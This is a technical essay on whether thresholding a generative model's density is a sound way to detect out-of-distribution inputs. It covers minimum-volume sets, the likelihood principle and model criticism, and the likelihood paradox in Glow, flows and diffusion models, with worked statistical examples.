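At about the same time as Bishop, Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* used this calculation to monitor the pointing system of a 34-metre antenna that communicated with spacecraft. A neural network could recognise normal operation and three common faults, but thousands of rarer faults were possible, so Smyth added an "unknown" state with a flat density over a bounded range of sensor features. In one trial, the system reported this state between the eighth and tenth minutes. Nobody had introduced a fault, but an inspection of the sensor data revealed large disturbances of unknown origin. The network without a density model also detected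 a problem, but classified it as one of the three common faults.

Smyth acknowledged that choosing a density for data of unknown origin is "basically ill-posed". But he argued that choosing a threshold directly is no easier, whereas a flat density and a prior determine the threshold automatically. He also noted that tighter bounds on the features improve novelty detection. In the Gaussian example, narrowing the range of novelties to between −5 and 5 moves the threshold inward from 3.65 to 3.46.

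Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved the general version of this result. They measure the density of normal data relative to a reference distribution, which need not be uniform, and show that the inputs more likely to come from the normal source than from the reference are exactly those above some density level. An ordinary classifier trained to separate real data from artificial points drawn from the reference can therefore detect anomalies. They stress that the reference is part of the definition of an anomaly, and that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour estimates, implicitly assume a uniform one.

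Later work often makes the same choice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) explicitly assumes, for lack of strong prior information about foreign data, that they are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the region where normal data are dense. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that such an approach is limited, because a classifier that is optimal for separating normal data from one foreign distribution still has to generalise to others. The choice of foreign distribution therefore matters even when a method leaves it implicit.

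### The smallest region that holds the normal data

A second argument for the density threshold does not need a probability distribution for novelties. Suppose we want to accept 95 percent of normal inputs. Many regions would do this, and it seems sensible to choose the smallest, since it leaves the least space in which a foreign input would be accepted. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, call the region with the least volume that contains at least a given share of the normal data a *minimum-volume set*.

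For a standard Gaussian, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95 percent of the data and is 3.92 long. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also holds 95 percent but is 4.08 long, because it replaces a stretch on the left with one on the right where the density is lower, and the new stretch must be longer to hold the same probability. In any number of dimensions and for a density of any shape, a region that contains every point above some density level is as small as possible for the probability it holds. Scott and Nowak note that the converse can fail if the density is flat over some area, because then it makes no difference which part of that area the region includes.

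The argument guarantees that if the density of foreign inputs never exceeds some value c, the fraction the detector misses is at most c times the volume of the region it accepts. Accepting the minimum-volume set makes this bound as low as possible. With c = 0.1 in the Gaussian example, the detector misses at most 39 percent of foreign inputs, however they are otherwise distributed. I find this the most convincing defence of the density threshold, because it replaces the assumption that anomalies are uniform with Steinwart and colleagues' weaker assumption that "anomalies are not concentrated".

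It also explains the common practice of setting the threshold so that 5 percent of normal inputs fall below it. Scott and Nowak prefer to specify the share of normal data because the resulting set does not depend on how far the uniform reference extends. Doubling the range of novelties in the example moved Bishop's threshold from 3.65 to 3.84, but the smallest interval containing 95 percent of the normal data still ends at 1.96.

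*Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) finds such a region without estimating a density. It treats the task as a Neyman–Pearson classification problem with artificial data as the second class. If the artificial points are uniformly distributed, the share of them inside a region measures its volume, so the smallest region is the one that contains the fewest artificial points.

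### For which foreign data is the density ranking optimal?

Järve and colleagues extend Bishop's argument from a single decision to the whole ranking. They prove that a score that depends only on p_in(x) can order inputs the same way as the likelihood ratio only if the ratio is itself a function of p_in(x). Two inputs with the same density under p_in must then also have the same density under p_out. If p_out is uniform, the ratio is proportional to p_in, so the condition holds and ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC.

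They show that uniformity is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Other foreign distributions work too, provided that the ratio p_in/p_out rises with p_in. The Gaussian example shows what happens when the foreign data vary and the normal data stay the same:

| Foreign data | AUROC of the density score | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
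| Gaussian, mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The wider Gaussian is not uniform, but its density falls more slowly away from the centre than that of the normal data, so density still ranks inputs correctly. For the shifted Gaussian, density raises some false alarms on the left, where foreign inputs hardly ever occur, but this worsens detection only slightly. The last row is a toy case from *FLatS* (2023) in which foreign inputs cluster where normal data are densest. An input at 0 is ten times as probable under the foreign source as under the normal one, while an input at 1 practically never comes from the foreign source. The density score therefore ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, even though it uses the exact density of the normal data.

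Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation of the inputs can always make foreign data uniform, but they leave the question to future work. In one dimension, someone who knows the foreign distribution can do this by replacing each input with the share of foreign inputs below it. But they could also use that knowledge to compute the likelihood ratio directly.

### Uniform images are noise

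The case for the density threshold therefore depends on three assumptions:

- Foreign inputs are uniform, or at least not concentrated where normal inputs are dense.
- The coordinates are fixed in advance, since stretching them unevenly changes both volumes and densities.
- The model's density is accurate enough to put inputs in the right order.

Density is hardest to estimate accurately where it is low, which is where the detector needs accuracy. A sample of 1,000 normal inputs from the Gaussian would usually contain none beyond 3.65, so the estimated density there depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. If the data really follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the density at 3.65 is about eight times as high, and the probability that an input there is novel is 11 percent instead of 50.

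The uniform assumption is reasonable for a few bounded measurements. Smyth used only two of his twelve sensor features in the density model, partly because density estimates need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. But in a uniform distribution over colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each of the 3,072 values is independent and all 256 levels are equally probable, so an image drawn from it almost always looks like television static. In an image drawn this way, the chance that a value lies within 10 levels of the one to its left is at most 21/256, or about 8 percent. The chance that this holds for all 2,976 pairs of horizontal neighbours, as it might in a picture of a clear sky, is less than one in 10³²⁰⁰.

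Images of house numbers, faces, bicycles and street scenes at night are not samples from the uniform distribution. Like the photographs in CIFAR-10, they belong to the tiny fraction of possible images in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A classifier trained to separate those photographs from uniform images would only have to learn to recognise static. The guarantee for minimum-volume sets does not help either. It bounds the share of missed inputs, but the bound becomes useless when out-of-distribution images are concentrated in so small a part of the space, because their density there is enormous. For this reason, methods that compare two models replace the uniform distribution with a more realistic one.

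Applying Bishop's rule literally shows how poorly its assumption that novel inputs are uniformly distributed fits the task. Under the uniform distribution, every image takes 8 bits per dimension, or 24,576 bits. With a 1 percent prior probability of novelty, an image is more likely novel than normal only if it takes more than about 24,583 bits under the trained model. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, averaged only 10,641 bits on CIFAR-10 test images and even fewer on images of house numbers, so the rule would classify both as normal with near certainty. Setting the threshold from the scores of normal images avoids this cutoff, but the ranking is still the optimal one for detecting uniform noise.

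## Does the likelihood principle support scoring inputs by density?

The likelihood principle may seem to justify a density threshold without any assumption about foreign data. The argument is that all the evidence in an observation is in its likelihood, and a trained generative model computes the likelihood of an image, so an image with a very low likelihood probably came from a different source than the training data.

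The argument overlooks that the likelihood principle concerns evidence about θ, and that this evidence lies in a whole column of the coin table. A trained model has only one θ, so a detector compares single entries from different columns. Under the principle, a single entry is not evidence about anything, because multiplying its whole column by a constant changes the entry but not the evidence.

The factorisation of p(x|θ) into g(T(x), θ) and h(x), which defined a sufficient statistic, makes the difference exact. If we compare two parameter values a and b for the same input, h(x) cancels:

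p(x|a) / p(x|b) = g(T(x), a) / g(T(x), b)

If we compare two inputs x and y under the same parameter value, it does not:

p(x|θ) / p(y|θ) = [g(T(x), θ) / g(T(y), θ)] · [h(x) / h(y)]

### Two counts with a common rate

Suppose a shop counts its customers in each of two hours. The model says that the counts are independent and that both follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate, with the same mean λ. The probability of the counts x₁ and x₂ is

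p(x₁, x₂|λ) = e^(−2λ) λ^(x₁ + x₂) · 1/(x₁! x₂!)

The part before the dot is g, which depends on the counts only through their total. The part after it is h.

The counts (5, 5) and (10, 0) both total 10, so their likelihood functions are proportional, and even the weak form of the principle implies that they provide the same evidence about λ. But h is 1/14,400 for (5, 5) and 1/3,628,800 for (10, 0), so (5, 5) is 252 times as probable as (10, 0), whatever λ is.

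Ten customers in one hour and none in the next would make most people doubt that the rate was the same in both. The likelihood function of λ gives no reason for this doubt, since five customers in each hour would produce the same function. The reason lies in the probability of the split given the total, which the principle sets aside. If the rate is the same in both hours and the total is 10, each customer is equally likely to have come in either hour, so the first count has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Whatever the value of λ, it is 5 with probability 252/1024, or 25 percent, and 10 with probability 1/1024, or 0.1 percent.

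A density score does include h, but multiplied by g, so the score alone does not distinguish a wrong parameter value from a wrong model. With λ = 5, the counts (10, 10) have probability 0.00033 and (10, 0) has probability 0.00012, compared with 0.031 for (5, 5). The counts (10, 10) suggest a busier shop, because a total of 20 is 48 times as probable with λ = 10 as with λ = 5. The likelihood principle covers this kind of evidence. No common rate makes (10, 0) more probable than λ = 5 does, so changing the rate cannot improve the fit.

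h does not always reveal a misfit either. For an ordered record of coin tosses, h is 1 for every sequence. Six heads followed by six tails would make us suspect that the tosses were not independent, but with a fair coin this sequence has the same probability as any other, 1/4096. To detect the misfit we have to choose a feature to look at, such as the number of runs (unbroken stretches of the same side). Six heads and six tails can occur in 924 orders, and only two of these have just two runs, so the probability of two runs given six heads is 0.2 percent if the tosses are independent. *More Auditing* (2018), a chapter by Mayo, quotes Cox's general description of such checks, which use one part of the information in the data to estimate the parameters and the other to criticise the model. In the shop example these parts are the total and the split, and in the coin record they are the number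 of heads and their order.

### Making "in" and "out" the parameter

The principle does apply to detection if the unknown parameter is the source of the input. Let θ have two possible values, "in" and "out", with p(x|in) = p_in(x) and p(x|out) = p_out(x). The likelihood function of an observed x then has just two entries. Since a common factor does not count, all the evidence that x provides about its source is in the ratio

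p_in(x) / p_out(x)

By the law of likelihood, an input x favours "out" over "in" only if p_out(x) is larger than p_in(x), however small p_in(x) is. The Neyman–Pearson lemma uses the ratio of the same two densities, but for a different purpose. It shows that thresholding this ratio gives the highest detection rate over many inputs for a given false-alarm rate, whereas the likelihood principle concerns the evidence from a single input.

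For unforeseen inputs, the hypothesis "this image came from somewhere else" does not specify a probability for the image, because it covers many possible sources, and the probability differs between them. To compute a likelihood ratio, one must either average over those sources, which requires a prior, or pick the source that fits the image best.

The shop example illustrates both. Here "out" means that the hours had different rates, with an expected share s of the customers coming in the first hour. The expected total is the same as under "in", so it cancels in the likelihood ratio. Averaging over all shares from 0 to 1 with equal weight gives each of the eleven possible splits of ten customers probability 1/11. The counts (10, 0) then favour different rates by 93 to 1, and (5, 5) favours a common rate by 2.7 to 1. These two ratios multiply to 252, the factor by which the densities differ,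 because equal weights make the rival hypothesis uniform over the splits, which is a small-scale version of Bishop's assumption. With a prior that expected only slight differences between the hours, (10, 0) would favour different rates less strongly.

If we instead choose the best-fitting share, (10, 0) gives s = 1 and favours different rates by 1,024 to 1, while (5, 5) gives s = 1/2 and a ratio of 1. This method can never favour a common rate, because an equal share is one of the candidates. In his comment on Mayo's 2014 article, Evans criticises Royall's pure likelihood theory for relying on such maximisation whenever a question concerns only part of the parameter. He points out that the result is not in general a likelihood function.

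For discrete data, maximising over every conceivable source selects one that always produces exactly x, so that p_out(x) = 1 and the ratio is p_in(x) itself. A density threshold is therefore a likelihood-ratio test, but its rival hypothesis is chosen to fit each input, like the predestined sequence of tosses in the objection to the law of likelihood. This rival has a higher likelihood than "in" on normal inputs too. At PixelCNN's average of 3.14 bits per dimension, an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph would count against "in" by about 2⁹⁶⁴⁶ to 1. For continuous data, there is no maximum. Detectors that train a second model to represent "out" avoid these problems by fixing the rival before they see the input.

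### Rare and surprising outcomes

A small probability means little by itself, as bridge hands show. The chance of being dealt all thirteen spades is one in 635,013,559,600, according to Science News Letter's *Thirteen Spades* (1935). Any other specific hand has exactly the same chance, as Philosophy Now's *On Probability and Life's Little Miracles* observes of whole deals. Players therefore get hands this improbable in every game, without suspecting the dealer of cheating.

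In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a *surprise index* to separate the rare from the surprising. As Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, explain, Weaver considered an outcome surprising only if its probability was small compared with those of the other possible outcomes. For outcome i, the index is

S_i = (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_n²) / p_i

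The numerator is the average probability of an outcome drawn from the model. *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) notes that when all outcomes are equally probable, the index is 1 for each, however many there are. A hand of thirteen spades therefore has an index of 1, like every other hand. For ten customers, the index is 0.7 for a (5, 5) split and 180 for a (10, 0) split.

With a fixed model, the numerator of Weaver's index is the same for every input, so the index ranks inputs in the same order as the density does and would not help a detector that ranks them wrongly. It does provide a scale for judging whether a low density is remarkable.

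The index also depends on how we describe the outcome. If we record only whether the hand was all spades, the two outcomes have very unequal probabilities, and the index for thirteen spades rises from 1 to about 635 billion. We describe the hand that way because we can imagine someone arranging it. Suppose one stacked deal in ten gives this player all the spades. The hand is then 63.5 billion times as probable under stacking as under an honest shuffle. Even if only one deal in a million is stacked, the odds are about 63,500 to 1 that this deal was stacked. Any particular ordinary hand is just as improbable under an honest shuffle, but a cheat has no reason to deal it.

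The rival hypothesis therefore explains our surprise better than the small probability does. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) similarly distinguishes an outcome's improbability within one model from surprise in the everyday sense, which arises from a comparison.

### Can one criticise a model without a rival?

Statisticians disagree about whether assessing a model always requires comparing it with another. This matters for density detectors because they have only one model. They test whether that model could plausibly have produced a single input, just as a model check does for a whole data set.

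R. A. Fisher's significance tests require a model and a choice of statistic, but no explicit rival. In the shop, the splits at least as uneven as (10, 0) are (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the p-value is 2/1024, or 0.2 percent. Some statisticians convert a p-value to bits as −log₂ p, called the S-value. It is 9 bits for (10, 0) and 0 bits for (5, 5), since every split is at least as uneven as an even one. With λ = 5, the negative log probabilities of the two outcomes are 13 bits and 5 bits. The density score thus assigns 5 bits to (5, 5) even though no outcome is more probable, because it measures how rare an outcome is rather than how far it departs from what the model predicts.

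The p-value takes (0, 10) into account, although it did not occur. This is what supporters of the likelihood principle object to, so a check of this kind seems to conflict with it. The statistician George Box resolved the conflict with a division of labour in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A model with a prior on its parameters splits into two factors:

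p(x, θ) = p(x) · p(θ|x)

The first factor is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of the data averaged over the prior and is used to criticise the model. The second is the posterior distribution, which is used to estimate θ. Bailey and Box (1980) state in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* that inference from the posterior is appropriate only after checks against the predictive distribution have failed to discredit the model.

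Box (1982) thought that Bayes's rule completely solved estimation and could help to compare several models, but he held that the most essential part of model criticism needed a frequentist justification. *More Auditing* quotes his view that the likelihood principle is "inapplicable to the criticism process". The critic wants to know whether a sample like the observed one was likely to occur at all, which requires considering the samples that could have occurred instead. Box accepted that a model check, unlike an estimate, may therefore depend on the plan for when to stop collecting data.

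Box did not rely on rival models because that would require us to know all of them in advance, which leaves no room for discovery. L. J. Savage had suggested reserving a small prior probability for "something else". Box found little comfort in this. Three models might have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 while a fourth, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable than the best of them. Including the fourth would reduce the third model's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001.

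*More Auditing* retells an example from Neyman that supports Box. Neyman tried a Poisson model for the number of moth larvae in each section of a field and found that it fit badly. An expert on the larvae explained that moths lay their eggs in batches and that the larvae crawl slowly, so a section with one larva probably has several. Neyman then devised a new distribution for clustered counts. He had found the misfit before he had a rival model, so criticism does not always require a rival.

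Mayo accepts these checks but asks Box why outcomes that did not occur should matter only there. An experimenter estimating an effect does not yet know whether it exists, so those outcomes and the stopping rule might seem just as relevant at that stage. She also notes that a textbook by George Casella and Roger Berger describes examining residuals (the differences between data and model) as a direct violation of the principle, whereas Box considers the principle inapplicable. She is unsure how much this difference in wording matters.

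Evans thinks it matters, because he has heard people argue that model checking violates the principle, so statisticians shouldn't do it. He considers these checks necessary in any analysis, since they test the statistician's own choices against the data. They can use the distribution of the data given a minimal sufficient statistic, as we did with the split of ten customers. This distribution doesn't depend on θ, so it adds no information about θ beyond what is in the likelihood function. If the principle is defined as a claim about evidence *given a model*, Evans is right that model checking doesn't violate it. But people who accept the principle because they think only the actual data should count still have to explain why (0, 10) becomes relevant once the model is in doubt.

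Strict likelihoodists and Bayesians avoid that difficulty by requiring a rival hypothesis. A likelihood ratio needs two hypotheses, and so does a shift in probability from one hypothesis to another. Peter Huber, whom Mayo quotes, concluded that orthodox Bayesians cannot ask whether a single model fits the data. Their best reply is that every bridge hand is improbable, so if improbability alone counted against a hypothesis, every deal would be evidence against an honest shuffle. A Fisherian avoids this conclusion by choosing a test statistic, but the choice usually reflects a rival hypothesis. For example, someone would count runs in a series of coin tosses only if they suspected that one toss might influence the next.

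In practice, many Bayesians compromise. The lecturers at CBMS-MUM (2012) joked that they had used p-values to check models after repeatedly telling their audience not to use them. They also mentioned a measure with a "more Bayesian (and likelihood) flavour", the density at the observed value divided by the maximum density. For (10, 0), given the total, this is 1/252. The measure resembles a likelihood ratio only superficially, because the maximum is over data rather than hypotheses, so it still ranks outcomes by density under one model.

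*Conflict and Surprise* (2013) proposes comparing the model under test with a rival model. The model under test relates several pieces of evidence, such as a patient's symptoms, to a common cause, while the rival treats them as independent. If the rival gives the observed combination a higher probability, the combination isn't typical of any cause in the model under test, and the user should be suspicious. The rival is used only to flag such inputs, so it need not be a plausible account of where the data came from. This method does compare hypotheses for a single input, and it requires much less than a correct p_out.

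By contrast, a density detector whose threshold accepts 95 percent of normal inputs is a Fisherian significance test. Its statistic is the density score, and the p-value is the share of normal inputs that score at least as low as x. The threshold does control the false alarm rate, but an error rate is not evidence under the likelihood principle. This control also does not favour density over other statistics, because a detector that flagged images with more blue than 95 percent of normal images would have the same false alarm rate.

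Someone who uses the density as the statistic must still decide which values are extreme. Williamson and colleagues used surprise measures to look for errors in a model of doctors' skills. They simulated data from the model and flagged results in both tails, so an unexpectedly good fit counted as well as a bad one. Typicality tests also flag both unusually high and unusually low densities. The usual threshold flags only low values, so it accepts an input whose density is far higher than that of any normal input.

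## What happened when deep generative models were tested?

At the end of 2017, speakers at a workshop on approximate Bayesian inference were still proposing Bishop's density threshold as a safeguard for neural networks. By then generative models could produce convincing images, which made the idea look practical. Nalisnick and colleagues tested it with Glow and found that the threshold would more readily accept images from sources absent from the model's training data than images from the source it was trained on.

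### Foreign images with higher density

This table gives the average number of bits for several kinds of image under two Glow models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on FashionMNIST. Fewer bits mean higher density.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 | 10,402 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 | 10,641 |
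| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey | 0.589 | 1,809 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 15.773 | 48,455 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training set | 2.902 | 2,275 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| FashionMNIST | Plain black | 0.339 | 266 |
| FashionMNIST | Random | 8.686 | 6,810 |

House numbers take about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than CIFAR-10 test images, and handwritten digits take about 880 fewer than clothing. Even the CIFAR-10 training images, whose density training had directly increased, take about 3,000 more bits than house numbers. The whole distribution of scores is shifted, so a few extreme images don't explain these averages. The model was a smaller version of Glow that fit on a single graphics processor, but it produced good samples, and its 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10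 is close to the 3.35 of the full-size original.

The threshold catches random images, as Bishop's argument for uniform noise implies. The CIFAR-10 model assigns them almost twice the 24,576 bits that a uniform distribution would. The threshold fails on images that are smoother or plainer than the training data, and a featureless grey square gets the highest density.

### Other models and other pairs

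Glow trained on CelebA again assigned higher density to the house numbers in SVHN than to the faces it was trained on. When trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, Glow assigned higher density to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) than to ImageNet. The difference was large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets. RealNVP, an older flow, behaved the same way.

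Nalisnick and colleagues then repeated the two original pairs with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and the foreign images again had the higher scores. The PixelCNN assigns probabilities to integer pixel values, and unlike continuous densities, these probabilities do not depend on the coordinates used to describe an image. The PixelCNN result therefore shows that the effect is not merely an artefact of using continuous densities.

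The failure is also asymmetric. Glow trained on SVHN assigns CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers, and Glow trained on MNIST assigns clothing a lower density than digits. A density threshold works on these pairs, so a researcher who had tested only them would have concluded that it was a good detector.

### Looking for the fault inside the flow

Nalisnick and colleagues took a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and separately plotted the two terms of its log density, log p(z) for the noise and log |det J(x)| for the stretching. The noise term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, as one would want. But the stretching term was clearly higher for house numbers, by enough to make their total log density higher too.

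This suggested that the stretching term was the cause. Training rewards a large determinant and so encourages the flow to be sensitive to small changes in the image, whereas many other methods penalise such sensitivity. To test this, they trained a constant-volume version of Glow. Some layers in ordinary Glow multiply values by factors that depend on the image. The new version replaced those multiplications with additions, so the determinant was the same for every image and could not affect the ranking.

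The constant-volume flow still gave house numbers a higher density than photographs. With the determinant fixed, the difference now came from the log p(z) term. For a standard Gaussian, this term is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre, so the flow must map house numbers closer to the centre on average than photographs.

Stopping training earlier would not have helped, because house numbers had the higher density throughout. Averaging several models did not help either. In an appendix, Nalisnick and colleagues remark that a likelihood function strictly concerns parameters rather than data, which is the distinction between the columns and rows of the coin table. They therefore tried a rough form of Bayesian averaging over parameters, using five Glow models with different random starting values, but the gap was nearly identical. An average of five densities is itself a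 density over inputs, so this detector still compared different inputs under one distribution.

They could, however, increase the density a model assigned to an image at will by moving the image's pixel values towards middle grey. This fits their explanation that images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. They advised against using density to recognise out-of-distribution inputs until someone understood the effect better, but they did not conclude that the models were defective.

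### A parallel report

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently reported the same reversal. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the density score had an AUROC of 0.075 against SVHN, which means that a random house number had a higher density than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in 92.5 percent of pairs.

Flagging high densities instead of low ones would not fix the detector. It would raise the score of 0.075 to 0.925, but it would also lower the same model's scores from 0.938 to 0.062 against small ImageNet pictures and from 1.00 to 0 against uniform noise. Choosing the right direction requires knowing what the foreign images will be like, and a density threshold was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

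Two other results show how much the outcome varies. A VAE trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.423 against MNIST, only slightly worse than guessing. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.506 on the same photographs turned upside down, because flipping a photograph barely changes its density under the model, even though a person would notice the difference.

### Images the model never produces

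Kamkari reports in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox* that a model trained on clothing never generates anything even remotely similar to a digit. This makes the result stranger, because one might expect a model that assigns digits a higher density than clothing to generate digits.

"Never" here means in the samples people have examined. If even 1 percent of samples were digits, a batch of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one, so digits must be rare, if they occur at all. Yet each digit's density under the model is higher than that of a typical piece of clothing by a factor of 2 raised to a power in the hundreds.

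In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) used a flow trained on FashionMNIST to score its own samples. It gave them notably lower densities than it gave MNIST digits. The samples come from exactly the distribution whose density the flow computes, so the ranking is wrong even when the normal inputs fit the model perfectly. The digits can have higher density and still almost never be sampled, because a region of very high density can hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

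### The easy half of SVHN

Many of these experiments use the official test set of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that this set does not have the same distribution as the official training set.

They compared random subsets of 10,000 images with the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections are in the features of an image classifier. Two subsets of the SVHN training set were 3.3 apart, but a training subset and a test subset were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. When they mixed all the SVHN images and split them again at random, the discrepancy disappeared.

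The test images appear to be easier versions of the training images. Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a VAE on the official training set, and both gave a higher density to the test set than to the training set. With the new split, the training images had the slightly higher density, as one would expect. Classifiers perform much the same with either split, which may be why nobody had noticed the difference.

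Some of the 3,300-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN may therefore reflect an unusually easy set of house numbers. Xiao and colleagues trained their generative models on SVHN rather than CIFAR-10, so we can't determine how much from their results. The mismatch cannot explain the whole phenomenon, because it also occurs between FashionMNIST and MNIST and between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and neither pair includes SVHN.

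The threshold succeeds when SVHN is the normal source, but SVHN's official test images have higher densities than a random sample of house numbers would, which makes them easier to separate from photographs. This may somewhat exaggerate how much better the threshold works in this direction than in the reverse. A threshold set on the training images would also accept more test images than intended.

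### Newer flows and diffusion models

Glow has long since ceased to be a state-of-the-art image model. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the tests with a continuous normalizing flow, which moves noise gradually along an ODE until it becomes an image. They trained it by flow matching, a method in which a network learns the velocity that each point should have on the way. Its density score gave these results:

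| Trained on | Foreign images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 |

The reversal and the asymmetry are almost as strong as they were for Glow in 2018. The result for CIFAR-10 against CelebA is less stable, since Choi and colleagues had measured 0.756 for that pair. Resizing the images can greatly change results on this pair. Bomatter and colleagues cite a different detector whose AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones, because enlarging had blurred them. Bomatter and colleagues therefore shrank the larger images in their own test.

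They also scored altered copies of CIFAR-10 photographs, which changed each picture's appearance but not its subject. The AUROC was 1.00 for each of four kinds of added noise, but 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for changed contrast. The detector thus usually scored a photograph as more normal after it was blurred. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two data sets, which differ in many ways. When they pooled the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, CIFAR-10 photographs had both the highest and the lowest densities, so a strict threshold in either direction would flag normal images first.

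Diffusion models have the same problem. Kamkari and colleagues found that one trained on FashionMNIST gave higher densities to MNIST than to FashionMNIST, and saw similar reversals on colour images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion transformer, a more recent design, can also fail badly.

Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved for plain density scores. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects the ranking by perturbing each input before scoring it, with stronger perturbations for inputs that are less similar to stored normal examples. The method therefore relies on a separate measure of similarity as well as the density. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still describes the reversal as the limit on how reliable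 likelihood-based scores are.

### Does it happen outside images?

Density often works well for tables of measurements. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE on ordinary credit-card transactions and obtained an AUROC of 0.946 for detecting fraud. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a simple flow on 47 tabular data sets, and its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest of the 14 methods compared. They argue that density works better on these tables than on images because most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels.

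Kim and colleagues' claim that reversals are rare depends partly on how they define a reversal. They count one only if a density score does worse than most rival detectors and even the smallest of these shortfalls exceeds a set margin. On the *yeast* data set, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, so anomalies usually had the higher density. This did not count as a reversal, because only 7 of the 13 rivals did better and one of them did so by just 0.0002. Kim and colleagues reason that a data set on which most detectors fail is hard. But under their rule, a single rival that is barely better can prevent a failure from counting, however far ahead the others are. The average AUROC does not depend on this definition, so it is better evidence that density is useful for tabular data.

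*FlowGuard* (2026) uses a flow to try to recognise artificial queries that an attacker sends to an energy system's intrusion detector in order to copy the detector. Low density indicates an attack here, but the paper warns that the direction "must be calibrated" for each model and kind of data. Legitimate queries are enough to set a threshold, but confirming the direction requires examples of the attack.

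Density scores have failed on DNA sequences from bacteria as well as on images. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work by Jie Ren and others, who studied both.

For text, Kim and colleagues used another network to turn each document into a list of numbers, and tested the flow only on those lists. The documents included newsgroup posts, news articles, Amazon reviews and film reviews. The flow's AUROC was 0.50 on the film reviews and 0.76 on the news articles, and the other deep detectors also did little better than guessing on the film reviews. Because the flow's densities were over numerical summaries, these results do not show how a density over the words themselves, or over an audio recording, would rank out-of-distribution inputs.

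## How can a model give high density to inputs it never generates?

A model trained on images of clothing can give digits a high density and still never generate them if they occupy very little volume, because the probability of generating them depends on both density and volume. In thousands of dimensions, volumes can differ by even larger factors than densities do. This does not show why simpler images get the higher density. Researchers have explained that in terms of typical sets, pixel variance, entropy and the dimension of the surface on which the data lie.

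### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose that normal data consist of 3,072 independent values, as many as in a small colour image, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the model knows this distribution exactly. In nats, the units of the natural logarithm, its log density is

log p(x) = −2,823 − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where its logarithm is −2,823. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the log density averages −2,823 − 1,536 = −4,359. Its standard deviation is only 39. The centre therefore scores 39 standard deviations above the average sample, and the model practically never produces a point near it.

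Suppose a foreign source has the same centre as the normal data but half the spread. Its squared values average 0.25, so its samples have an average log density of −3,207, which is 1,152 nats above the normal average. Ranking by density would put the foreign sample above the normal one in practically every pair, even though the model is perfect.

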